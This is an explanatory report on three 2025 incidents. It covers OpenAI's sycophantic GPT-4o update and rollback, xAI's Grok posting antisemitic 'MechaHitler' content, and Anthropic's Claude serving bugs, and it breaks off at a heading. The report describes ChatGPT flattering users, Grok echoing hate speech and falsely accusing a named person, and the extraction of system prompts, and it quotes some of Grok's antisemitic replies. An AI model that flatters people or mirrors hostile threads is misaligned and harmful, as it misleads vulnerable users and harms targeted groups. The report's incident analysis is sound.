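OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and watched early usage and feedback through the weekend. By Sunday, April 27, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company had decided to drop the update, HH, and go back to an earlier version. On Monday, the teams responsible for ChatGPT met in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters to work out what had gone wrong.

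OpenAI did not publish the text of Sunday night's change to the system prompt. Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for getting models to reveal their instructions, extracted the versions from before and after, and Willison compared them. The old prompt contained an instruction to adapt to the user during the conversation, with the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new prompt replaced this with "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." It also included an instruction to maintain professionalism and grounded honesty.

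The comparison led many people to blame the old wording. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, encouraged this by writing that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found "an antidote". But Willison noted in a correction that OpenAI later confirmed the line about matching the user's vibe had not caused the problem. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The new instruction was a stopgap, and Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, soon called system prompts too blunt a tool to control how a model disagrees with people.

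Such an instruction can also hide the fault. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says that telling a model not to be sycophantic may teach it to avoid only obvious sycophancy. The prompt patch probably made ChatGPT less embarrassing within hours, but it is less clear how much the patch reduced the subtler agreement that could lead someone to quit their medication.

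OpenAI began restoring the old weights on Monday night, starting with free users. On Tuesday, April 29, Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users should follow "hopefully later today", according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI did not explain this order, which left paying customers with HH the longest, although with the new system prompt.

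OpenAI spread the rollback over about a day to keep the service stable. Replacing the model on too many machines at once would have left too few to handle the traffic, and any setup mistake would have affected everyone. OpenAI moved free users first, which, intentionally or not, gave engineers a chance to find such mistakes before moving everyone else.

Lambert puts the whole episode at about three and a half days, which roughly matches the time from the end of the rollout on Friday to the announcement on Tuesday. A paying user who received HH on Thursday may have had it for about five days.

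### The version that came back

In its posts, OpenAI describes the restored model only as "the previous GPT-4o version" and an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version released in late March 2025, known internally as GG. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, however, the company reverted to `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, the November 2024 snapshot.

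OpenAI much more likely returned to the March version than to the November one. It wrote in its April 29 notice that it had reverted "the most recent update", and the previous update in its release notes is dated March 27. A return to November would also have removed a January update that gave GPT-4o more recent knowledge and a better understanding of images. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the March version, had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI did not want to lose by going back further.

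The November date probably comes from the way OpenAI names its models. On March 27 the company made GG available to API customers under the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` and planned to bring GG's improvements to a dated model within weeks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) points out that OpenAI never issued a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o. The November snapshot is still the newest fixed version of the model, so anyone looking through OpenAI's public list for the version before April would have found that one. OpenAI removed `chatgpt-4o-latest` in February 2026, so researchers can no longer use it to compare GG with its predecessors.

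GG, the version OpenAI went back to, was also sycophantic. Fortune reported that Altman admitted on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. The trouble may have started earlier. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a surge of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. GG came out on March 27, so some of the emails may well concern an older version.

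The rollback was complete in the sense that OpenAI had withdrawn HH from all users by about April 29. But a rollback removes only what the latest update added. If GG was already more sycophantic than earlier versions, that part of the problem remained for the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT. OpenAI could not have said how large that part was, because its release process had no sycophancy test with which to compare HH, GG and older versions. OpenAI described GG as "more balanced", which was true relative to HH, but HH was a low standard for comparison.

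Users may not have got back exactly the ChatGPT of early April. Goldman wrote on May 1 that the prompt against flattery was the one in use after the rollback. If that is right, OpenAI was running its March weights under instructions written to restrain a different model. The prompt probably helped, in which case part of any improvement came from it rather than from the old weights.

In his April 29 post, Altman promised further fixes to the model's personality. OpenAI's release notes list no new version of GPT-4o between then and August, when GPT-5 replaced it as the default. They record only one change to GPT-4o in that time, a May 12 edit to its system instructions to make the image generator work more reliably. OpenAI had just promised to announce even subtle updates. If it did so, GG or something very close to it remained the default for more than three months.

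Adler asked in the title of a post whether ChatGPT was really fixed, and also wondered what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law found some evidence that sycophancy persisted.

### Promised changes

OpenAI announced changes in both posts. The first, from April 29, was mostly about the model. OpenAI would refine its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, add safeguards for honesty, and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It would also let users choose among several default personalities and look for ways to gather broader, more democratic feedback. The postmortem of May 2 dealt with the release process:

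- OpenAI will treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
- It will give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It will add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
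- For some updates, it will first run an "alpha" phase in which interested users can try the model and comment.
- It will announce updates to ChatGPT's models, including subtle ones, and explain their known limitations.

The first of these changes matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong. OpenAI must now explicitly approve a model's behaviour, whereas before it could launch a model despite a warning from its model designers without breaking any procedure. It did not promise that testers could stop a release by themselves, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give their unease when a model scores well.

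Outsiders can partly check the last promise. OpenAI listed limitations with two releases in June 2025, the o3-pro model and an upgrade to its voice mode. Its notes on the updates to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.3 Instant in March describe only improvements. Users now learn that such an update exists and roughly what OpenAI meant it to do, which is more than they learned in August 2024, but they often don't learn what might have become worse.

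### Reactions to the response

Most of the argument about the rollback concerned how much OpenAI disclosed and whether it had learned the right lesson. Few people complained that the rollback was slow. Willison (2025) found the company's first post "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good postmortem of a service outage. Lambert thought OpenAI had handled the response very well and expected people to cite the postmortem as one of the best descriptions of how a leading laboratory decides on a release. Lambert also credited the company for publishing a Model Spec. Because the spec forbids sycophancy, outsiders could see that OpenAI had failed by its own standard without having to argue about what the standard should be.

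Adler was also glad that OpenAI had openly admitted having no deployment tests for sycophancy, but hoped it would now write tests for every goal in the Model Spec. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar demand in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a long critique of OpenAI's account. He complained that OpenAI adds a test for whichever fault has just embarrassed it, and so remains exposed to the next one. He proposed giving the expert testers a veto. If they feel that something is wrong, the company must either find out what it is or convince them otherwise before it can launch.

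A veto would probably have stopped HH, at least for a while. It would also delay some good models, since testers often find a new model strange just because it is new. OpenAI would need to know how often their unease is justified, and it has not published anything on that. A veto seems easiest to defend for an update like this one, where waiting another week would have harmed users very little.

Several critics objected to the reward signal itself. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the disclosure but considered any training on thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that a model that learns to exploit a mathematics test will produce some bad mathematics, but one that learns to exploit users' reactions will try to manipulate the users. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI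 had not promised to stop using clicks as a reward, only to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may help, but satisfaction is still a measure of what users like.

Others doubted that any quick fix would work. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully solving the problem would require substantial changes to how developers train models. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that people had noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy only because the model was so bad at it. A model that flattered users more subtly might have drawn no complaints and done even better in the A/B test. OpenAI recognized this fault within three days because users found it ridiculous, but it can't count on the next fault being so obvious to users.

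Georgetown Law's brief, whose authors include former chief technologists of two US consumer protection agencies, is the most sceptical about disclosure. They wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged outside verification. They wanted to know who had approved the release, what score a model needed to pass, and how OpenAI had informed users who received answers it later called a safety concern.

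The brief also links the update to departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 and to reports that the company had cut its safety testing time. This criticism is weaker than the brief's others. OpenAI did run a human check on HH, which worked at least partly. More testing time might have produced a sycophancy evaluation, but it would not by itself have changed how the company weighed the testers' doubts against the A/B results.

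Some of the missing records may still become public. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records, including those on model sycophancy.

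## xAI's Grok instructions of July 2025

OpenAI used a prompt patch in April 2025 to contain a fault in GPT-4o's weights. Ten weeks later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a failure that it blamed on instructions alone. Its chatbot Grok runs a public account, @grok, on the social network X and replies to anyone who tags it in a post. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 1.1 million posts from threads involving the bot, found that users often ask it to referee political arguments. On July 8, 2025, the bot posted praise of Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and insulted Jews.

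### Earlier changes to the prompt

xAI had already had trouble with Grok's system prompt twice that year. In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had thought the change would help, and wrote that xAI had reverted it as soon as users pointed it out, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*.

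The second change came at about 3:15 am Pacific time on May 14. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. These replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. *Don't Change My View* (2025) notes that xAI never released the altered prompt.

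Later accounts sometimes confuse the May and July incidents. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) attributes the July posts to "unauthorized changes", but xAI used that phrase for the May incident and described the July one as a coding accident.

### Sixteen hours on X

xAI gave its explanation in a series of posts on July 12, and the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces most of the text. At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday, July 7, the company updated code "upstream" of the bot, which presumably means code that prepares a request before the model receives it. The update brought obsolete code back into use, and this code added eleven old instructions to the ones the bot was meant to have. xAI's staff noticed bad replies on Tuesday morning and started to investigate. At about 3:13 pm, a little over 16 hours after the update, they disabled the bot on X because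 of "increased abusive usage".

By then, Grok had claimed in one thread to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an apparently unrelated account with the surname Steinberg, and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. It added, "and that surname? Every damn time", a reference to an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and other users got it to write violent rape stories. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

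xAI had recognized the problem by noon at the latest, 13 hours after the update, but the bot kept running for at least three hours more. It seems to have stopped in two steps, since NPR reports that it first gave up text and for a while answered only with images.

xAI apparently did not yet know what was wrong when it switched the bot off. On the same Tuesday it removed an instruction from the published prompt that had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In its statement four days later, it blamed different instructions. A rollback of the most obvious recent change would therefore have left the obsolete code running, if xAI's later diagnosis is right. The switch-off also spared everything else, since xAI's other services did not use the faulty code.

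### How xAI found the instructions

Most of the eleven added instructions were ordinary, such as those telling the bot to reply in the language of the post, leave out links and admit when it was guessing. xAI looked for the harmful ones by ablation, a method Anthropic also used on a Claude Code prompt in 2026.

To find which line of a prompt causes bad replies, engineers remove a line, have the model answer the same posts many times, and check whether its replies improve. Removing one line at a time can miss a fault that two lines each cause independently, because the remaining line still causes it. Testing every combination of eleven lines would take $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ versions, so engineers would normally try only the most likely ones. xAI did not publish how many versions or posts it tested, or how often each version produced a bad reply.

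It named three passages as the main culprits:

- The bot should speak bluntly, even if that offended politically correct people.
- It should work out a post's tone, context and language and mirror them in its reply.
- It should answer "just like a human" and hold the reader's interest, without repeating information already in the post.

The second of these instructions best explains the echoing. The bot sees earlier posts in a thread as well as the question, so if those posts are hostile to Jews, an instruction to reflect their tone and context amounts to a request for a hostile reply. A refusal would have fit poorly with the instruction to be engaging, and the line about political correctness removed one reason to hold back. The ban on repetition may have made matters worse, because a model that has to match a post's tone without restating its content must add something of its own. Its reply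 then becomes part of the thread, giving the next reply more hostile text to match. xAI described roughly this effect, saying that the instructions had led the bot to reinforce any leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread.

Musk gave a shorter explanation on July 9, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without prompting, and in the Steinberg thread Grok itself seems to have introduced the remark about the surname. Screenshots can't show whether users prompted these remarks, because posts to Grok can contain instructions that readers do not see.

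Grok also copied the tone of hostile users outside those 16 hours. Migliarini and colleagues ran the bot's replies from March to October 2025 through an automatic toxicity detector, which flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%. The researchers read these and found two common causes. Some users had asked the bot to play a character, and others had written aggressively and received a reply in the same style. The count is little help in judging July 8 itself. The detector found no identity attacks in the seven months, probably in part because X had deleted the worst posts before the researchers could collect them.

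### What xAI repaired

xAI deleted the added instructions, removed the code responsible and, in its words, "refactored the entire system", which means that it reorganized the code. It then simulated the threads that had gone wrong to check that the bot no longer responded in the same way. It also reported adding monitoring and new checks before release. The bot was posting again by the time Engadget covered the apology, so X users were without it for a few days at most.

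The new checks may have filled a gap. xAI said it normally tests a new model alone, then connects it to the bot and tests the whole system, including the prompt, against the kinds of people who use X. This procedure starts with a new model, but the July 7 update changed only the code around the model, and xAI did not say whether it had run any of these tests on that update.

xAI also promised to publish the bot's new system prompt. It had made much the same promise in May, and publication had not helped in July. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. That fits xAI's explanation, since old code had added the line, but it means that nobody could have found the fault by reading GitHub. Willison wanted xAI to publish new prompts automatically whenever it put them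 into use, instead of by hand. To catch a fault like this one, xAI would have to publish the complete text that reaches the model, including anything that other code inserts.

Grok's behaviour soon changed again without explanation. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes repeated tests in autumn 2025 in which Grok 4 scored a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October, the website version gave it scores from 10 to 92, averaging 33. Two weeks later, every score was between 70 and 75. The average score through the API was 24.8 both times, which suggests that xAI had changed something specific to the website. xAI had not documented any new version.

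### Doubts about the explanation

xAI's 16 hours do not cover everything that went wrong. On Friday, July 4, Musk had announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On Sunday evening the company published new prompt lines, including the one about politically incorrect claims and another telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The Verge's article *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* gives the time as 7:01 pm Eastern, although an expert cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, dated the change to Monday.

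Before the lines appeared on GitHub, Grok had told a user that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood and that critics saw their influence as subversive. *Did You Try ‘Improved’ Grok?* (Amin, 2025) covered this reply about 27 hours before the upstream update, so the obsolete code can't have caused it unless xAI has the date wrong. The new prompt lines could have caused it if xAI started using them before publishing them.

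The weekend's prompt affected Grok's politics. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, adding the prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt but named the left under the July 6 prompt. The test showed a shift to the right, but it gives no reason to think that the published lines alone would have led Grok to praise Hitler.

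Several observers doubted from the start that the instructions could have caused Grok's behavior. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing of New York University says a change in training is a more likely cause than a system prompt. Messing would have expected xAI to suppress hate speech in post-training, or at least to run a separate model to detect it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *No Grok No* the day after the incident, was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused similar behavior. He thought fine-tuning was the most likely explanation.

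Both were writing before xAI named the other instructions, so part of their objection no longer applies. xAI doesn't blame the line they found too weak, and it restored a reworded version of that line on July 12, which makes sense if its ablations had traced the problem elsewhere. There is also some evidence against a change in the weights. Mowshowitz noted reports that the private Grok, which people use in its own tab on X, had behaved normally on the day the public bot went wrong. If both used the same weights, something other than the weights must have caused the difference.

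The model's weights may still have mattered. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", but an ablation that changes the prompt and keeps the model fixed cannot establish that. It can only show which lines set off the behaviour in Grok. To learn whether Grok was unusually easy to set off, xAI would have had to give the same eleven instructions to other models, and it has not reported doing so. Musk himself pointed to the model on July 12. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to steer Grok between "woke" answers and MechaHitler with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025).

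xAI has also left open why instructions it had presumably used before should suddenly have had such an effect. One possibility is that they had never run alongside the prompt of that weekend. Mowshowitz cites an observer who found that a larger edit two days before the incident had removed warnings to be careful with posts on X and web search results. A bot that has lost those warnings and then receives an order to match the tone of a thread might well do worse than either change would suggest. This is speculation, but it would reconcile xAI's ablation with the trouble that began before July 7.

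It is easier to believe that the incident was an accident. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of xAI, thought Musk would have prevented the outcome if he had foreseen it, since it embarrassed him and discredited his campaign against "woke" AI. But xAI had written the old instructions itself and was deliberately making Grok less politically correct when they came back.

### The return of "MechaHitler"

xAI released Grok 4, a new model, on July 9. That weekend its most expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, told people that its surname was Hitler, according to The Verge's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*. xAI explained on July 15 that Grok 4 has no surname, so when someone asked for one it searched the internet, where it found the viral meme about "MechaHitler".

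The new model had thus picked up the old bot's words, although xAI had already removed the code and instructions behind them. Restoring an earlier prompt could not have prevented this, because any version of Grok that looked itself up online could find the meme, and prompts written before the meme existed contained no warning about it. Deleting the bot's posts was not enough either, because screenshots and news reports had spread beyond X.

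xAI therefore had to write something new. Willison (2025) found the added instruction on GitHub. When a question concerns Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and the model should avoid searching there. xAI later added the words "even when asked". A second new line told Grok to form its own views instead of relying on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI", because the model had also been searching for Musk's opinions when people asked for its own.

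On the same day, according to The Decoder, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, so it reverted one part of Grok's instructions while fixing another forward. A Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* goes further and tells the model to reject inappropriate earlier Grok output that it finds in searches. These instructions work only when the model follows them, and they do not cover training. xAI trains Grok partly on posts from X, so unless it filters out the July 8 posts and the many copies of and jokes about them, later models may learn the meme without searching for it.

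## Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

In August 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers because of three faults in the serving stack, which overlapped for about a week. Anthropic had not changed the models' weights. By contrast, OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's flattery on new weights, and xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on old instructions.

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. According to Anthropic, users should get equally good answers whichever chips produce them. But each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, so engineers have to check every change to the serving software on several systems. Willison (2025) admitted in *17th September 2025* to not having appreciated how much complexity this adds.

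### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. On August 12, 2025, Anthropic began offering a million-token window for Claude Sonnet 4, five times the previous limit, according to Willison's *12th August 2025*. From August 5, a week before the launch, Anthropic's router was mistakenly sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests, at first about 0.8%, to the separate servers set up for the longer window.

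The misrouting spread along with the longer context window. It reached Bedrock on August 12, where it affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Vertex AI got the longer window on August 26, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025). The misrouting began there a day later and affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

Anthropic has not explained why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. One common way to lengthen a context window is to rescale the numbers that encode each token's position in the text, which can make a model slightly less accurate on short texts. Anthropic may have done something similar.

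On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic reported that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message misrouted.

Some users fared much worse than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled someone's request, the router tended to send that person's later messages to the same server. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 messages each, and the router misdirects 0.8% of all messages. If it chose a server afresh for every message, about 550 people would get at least one worse answer, but few would get more than two or three. If it always kept to its first choice, eight people would get 100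 worse answers each and the other 992 would get none. Those eight would be sure that the model had deteriorated, but almost nobody else would recognize the problem they described. Anthropic's router was between these extremes.

Anthropic repaired the routing logic instead of reverting it, and began deploying the repair on September 4, 30 days after the fault began. Restoring the setup from before August 5 would presumably have meant removing the long-context servers from service, which customers were already using. Reverting only the load-balancing change of August 29 might have brought the share of misrouted requests back to around 0.8%. Anthropic does not say whether it tried this.

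The repair took another two weeks to reach everyone. Anthropic finished installing it on its own platform and Vertex AI by September 16, and on Bedrock by September 18. Anthropic's status page had already described the fault as resolved on September 9.

### Tokens that should have been rare

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. An optimization meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belonged in that position. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic has not published the share of requests affected. Customers of Bedrock and Vertex AI did not have this problem.

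Even a rare fault in choosing tokens can spoil many answers, because the software chooses again for every token. Suppose the fault corrupts one token in a thousand. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens contains at least one corrupted token is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

This is 0.5% for a five-token answer, 39% for a 500-token answer, and over 99% for a 5,000-token coding session. The fault would therefore hardly affect scores on a multiple-choice benchmark, while people using a coding agent could run into it every day.

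The model then continues from the corrupted text. It may carry on in English after a stray Thai word. But if the wrong token is a plausible variable name or digit, the model may build on it, and the user sees what looks like poor reasoning. Misrouting is even harder to recognize, since the answer may just be worse throughout.

Anthropic reverted the change one model at a time. A status notice of August 29, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), almost certainly describes this fault, although it gives the cause only as "a rollout of our inference stack". In it, Anthropic warned that users of Claude Opus 4.1 might have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling" between August 25 and 28. When it posted the notice, Anthropic had reverted the rollout for Opus 4.1, after 56.5 hours, and found the same fault in Opus 4, which it was still rolling back.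 The postmortem dates the end of the problem on both models to August 28, so it is probably a day or two early for Opus 4.

The fault remained in Sonnet 4 until September 2, five days after Anthropic fixed it in Opus 4.1. Anthropic does not explain the delay. Its engineers may at first have thought the fault affected only the Opus models, since they did not discover that Opus 4 was also affected until after they had fixed Opus 4.1.

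### How top-k selection lost the best token

The last of the three faults came from the code that decides which tokens the model can output. Claude uses top-p sampling, which adds up the probabilities of the tokens, starting with the most probable, until the total reaches a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the remaining tokens. This prevents the model from occasionally producing a nonsensical word.

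To apply the threshold, the software has to find the most probable tokens. Top-k selection does this by picking out the $k$ largest numbers in a list, which is surprisingly slow on chips designed mainly to multiply matrices. In *Faster Approx. Top-K*, Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025) timed it in another part of a language model. On one kind of TPU, finding the largest 2% of a layer's values took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that had produced them. Selection is harder still for Claude's models because they are too large for one chip, so the numbers to compare are spread across dozens of chips.

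Anthropic therefore used a faster, approximate method, which Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, had developed at Google. It divides the list into groups, takes the largest number from each, and sorts only those. If two of the true top $k$ are in the same group, it loses the smaller one. When the numbers fall at random into $L$ groups, the expected share of the true top $k$ that the method finds, known as its recall, is

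$$\mathbb{E}[\text{recall}] = \left(\frac{L-1}{L}\right)^{k-1}$$

Using more groups loses fewer of the top tokens but requires more sorting. Google's programming library JAX, which includes the method, aims for a recall of 95% by default. Finding the top 40 tokens at that level takes about 780 groups, so the chips sort 780 numbers instead of a whole vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens or more.

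Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The capital of France is", and the software should keep the top three of eight possible tokens. The approximate method puts them into four groups: "Paris" with "home", "a" with "the", "located" with "purple", and "known" with "Lyon". The most probable token should always be kept, because no other token in its group is more probable. After the selection, the software scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%.

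| Token | Model's probability | After correct top-3 selection | After approximate selection | If the best token is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 72% | 83% | 85% | – |
| a | 8% | 9% | 9% | 40% |
| the | 7% | 8% | – | 35% |
| located | 5% | – | 6% | 25% |
| four others | 8% | – | – | – |

The approximate method drops "the", which shares a group with "a", and includes "located" instead. "Paris" remains by far the most likely token, and no user would notice the difference. But if a fault drops "Paris", the model has to start with a token it would otherwise produce only occasionally. It can still complete the sentence correctly by writing "a city called Paris". In arithmetic or code it may not be able to recover this way, because often only one token is right.

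Engineers could not have found this fault by measuring recall. If the software loses only the most probable of 40 tokens, its recall is 97.5%, which is above the target.

### The workaround that hid the compiler fault

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had already found that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when the model should always choose that token. The cause was a mismatch in rounding. Claude's models compute token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but part of the TPU is designed for 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. XLA, the compiler that translates programs into instructions for the chip, can therefore run some steps at the higher precision to save time.

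A simplified example shows how this can remove the most probable token. Suppose one step calculates the highest probability as 0.4010, and the next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second step uses the figure rounded to the 16-bit format, about 0.4004, the most probable token falls below the threshold and the software discards it.

The engineers put in a workaround for temperature zero. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a compiler setting that permits the extra precision and is on by default. They rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they believed they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the approximate top-k operation, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The new code exposed this bug to users.

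The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic's postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26 as the deployment date, and its status page gives August 26. The bug did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI customers, and Anthropic has not published what share of traffic was affected.

Anthropic restored the earlier code for Haiku 3.5 on September 4, after about nine days. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing that users' complaints about that model fitted the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation, but restored the earlier code for that model too as a precaution.

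Reverting ended the harm, but the bug was still in the compiler. Anthropic started working with Google's compiler team on a fix and meanwhile replaced approximate top-k with the exact version, which its engineers found was no longer as slow as it had been. They also moved some more calculations to 32-bit precision. The new code is slightly less efficient. It can also treat tokens near the top-p threshold slightly differently, so Anthropic suggested that some customers might want to adjust their top-p settings.

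### Why recognition took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. It started an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

An average over all requests would not have helped much at that stage. Suppose Sonnet 4 completes 80% of a set of test tasks on the right servers but only 70% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of tasks go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points. Engineers would need about four million tasks in each group to detect that drop, by the rule of thumb for A/B tests. If 16% of tasks were misrouted, they would need about 10,000.

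Before fully releasing a change, Anthropic's engineers ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed measurements, tried the system by hand, and deployed the change to a small group. None of these checks revealed the problems users were reporting. According to Anthropic, one reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final answer may miss them. The company also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary even when nothing is wrong.

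The complaints were hard to interpret because the faults overlapped. For about a week from August 26, Sonnet 4 requests to Anthropic's own API could be affected by misrouting, corrupted tokens and possibly the compiler bug. Haiku 3.5 requests could be affected only by the compiler bug, and Bedrock requests only by a small amount of misrouting. No single fault would have explained the problems in all three groups.

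Anthropic also had no good way to link complaints to its own recent changes. When complaints surged on August 29, its engineers did not immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. They were also telling users about the Opus rollback that day, so they may have thought they already had an explanation for the surge.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search because they restrict when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers could examine a bad answer if the user reported it through Claude Code's bug-report command or clicked thumbs-down, but a complaint on social media usually gave them only a description.

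Even with an example, the compiler bug was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result depended on which operations ran before and after the selection, and on whether debugging tools were on. A small test program that Anthropic sent to Google failed on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Faults like these are common in the software that runs language models. *FailureAtlas* (2026) calls them "silent" because the server reports success and passes every standard health check while the answer is wrong. Engineers find crashes more easily, so silent faults are probably underrepresented in public bug reports. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study of 929 bugs in five programs for running models. More than 35% of those bugs caused wrong output, hangs or other trouble without a crash.

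*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs. In one case, a mistake in how vLLM determined which earlier tokens Google's Gemma 3 model could use lowered the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark by nearly 30%. No error message appeared, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. About 19% of the 70 errors came solely from limited numerical precision, with no mistake in the program's logic.

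Gu and colleagues also built a tool that automates the search. It runs the same model in a second, trusted program, compares the two programs' intermediate results, and looks for the first component where they differ by more than normal rounding would explain. On their collection of real errors, it identified the right component on the first attempt 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30 per case. The compiler bug might have been difficult for such a tool to find, because recording intermediate results could have made the bug disappear. The tool could not have found the misrouting, which happened before a request reached the model.

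OpenAI had a similar problem a few weeks after Anthropic. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how engineers investigated complaints that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had got worse. They found several small causes rather than one large one, including a sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI had changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. They also tested each type of hardware separately, found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and removed them.

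Willison (2025) noted in *30th August 2025*, when Anthropic admitted the Opus fault, that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. Engineers therefore have some reason to discount them. Some people suspect companies of secretly lowering quality to save money. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality in response to demand, time of day or server load, and nothing in the record contradicts the denial. But two of the faults did involve attempts to make the servers faster, one through the optimization that corrupted tokens and the other through approximate top-k.

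### Changes to production testing

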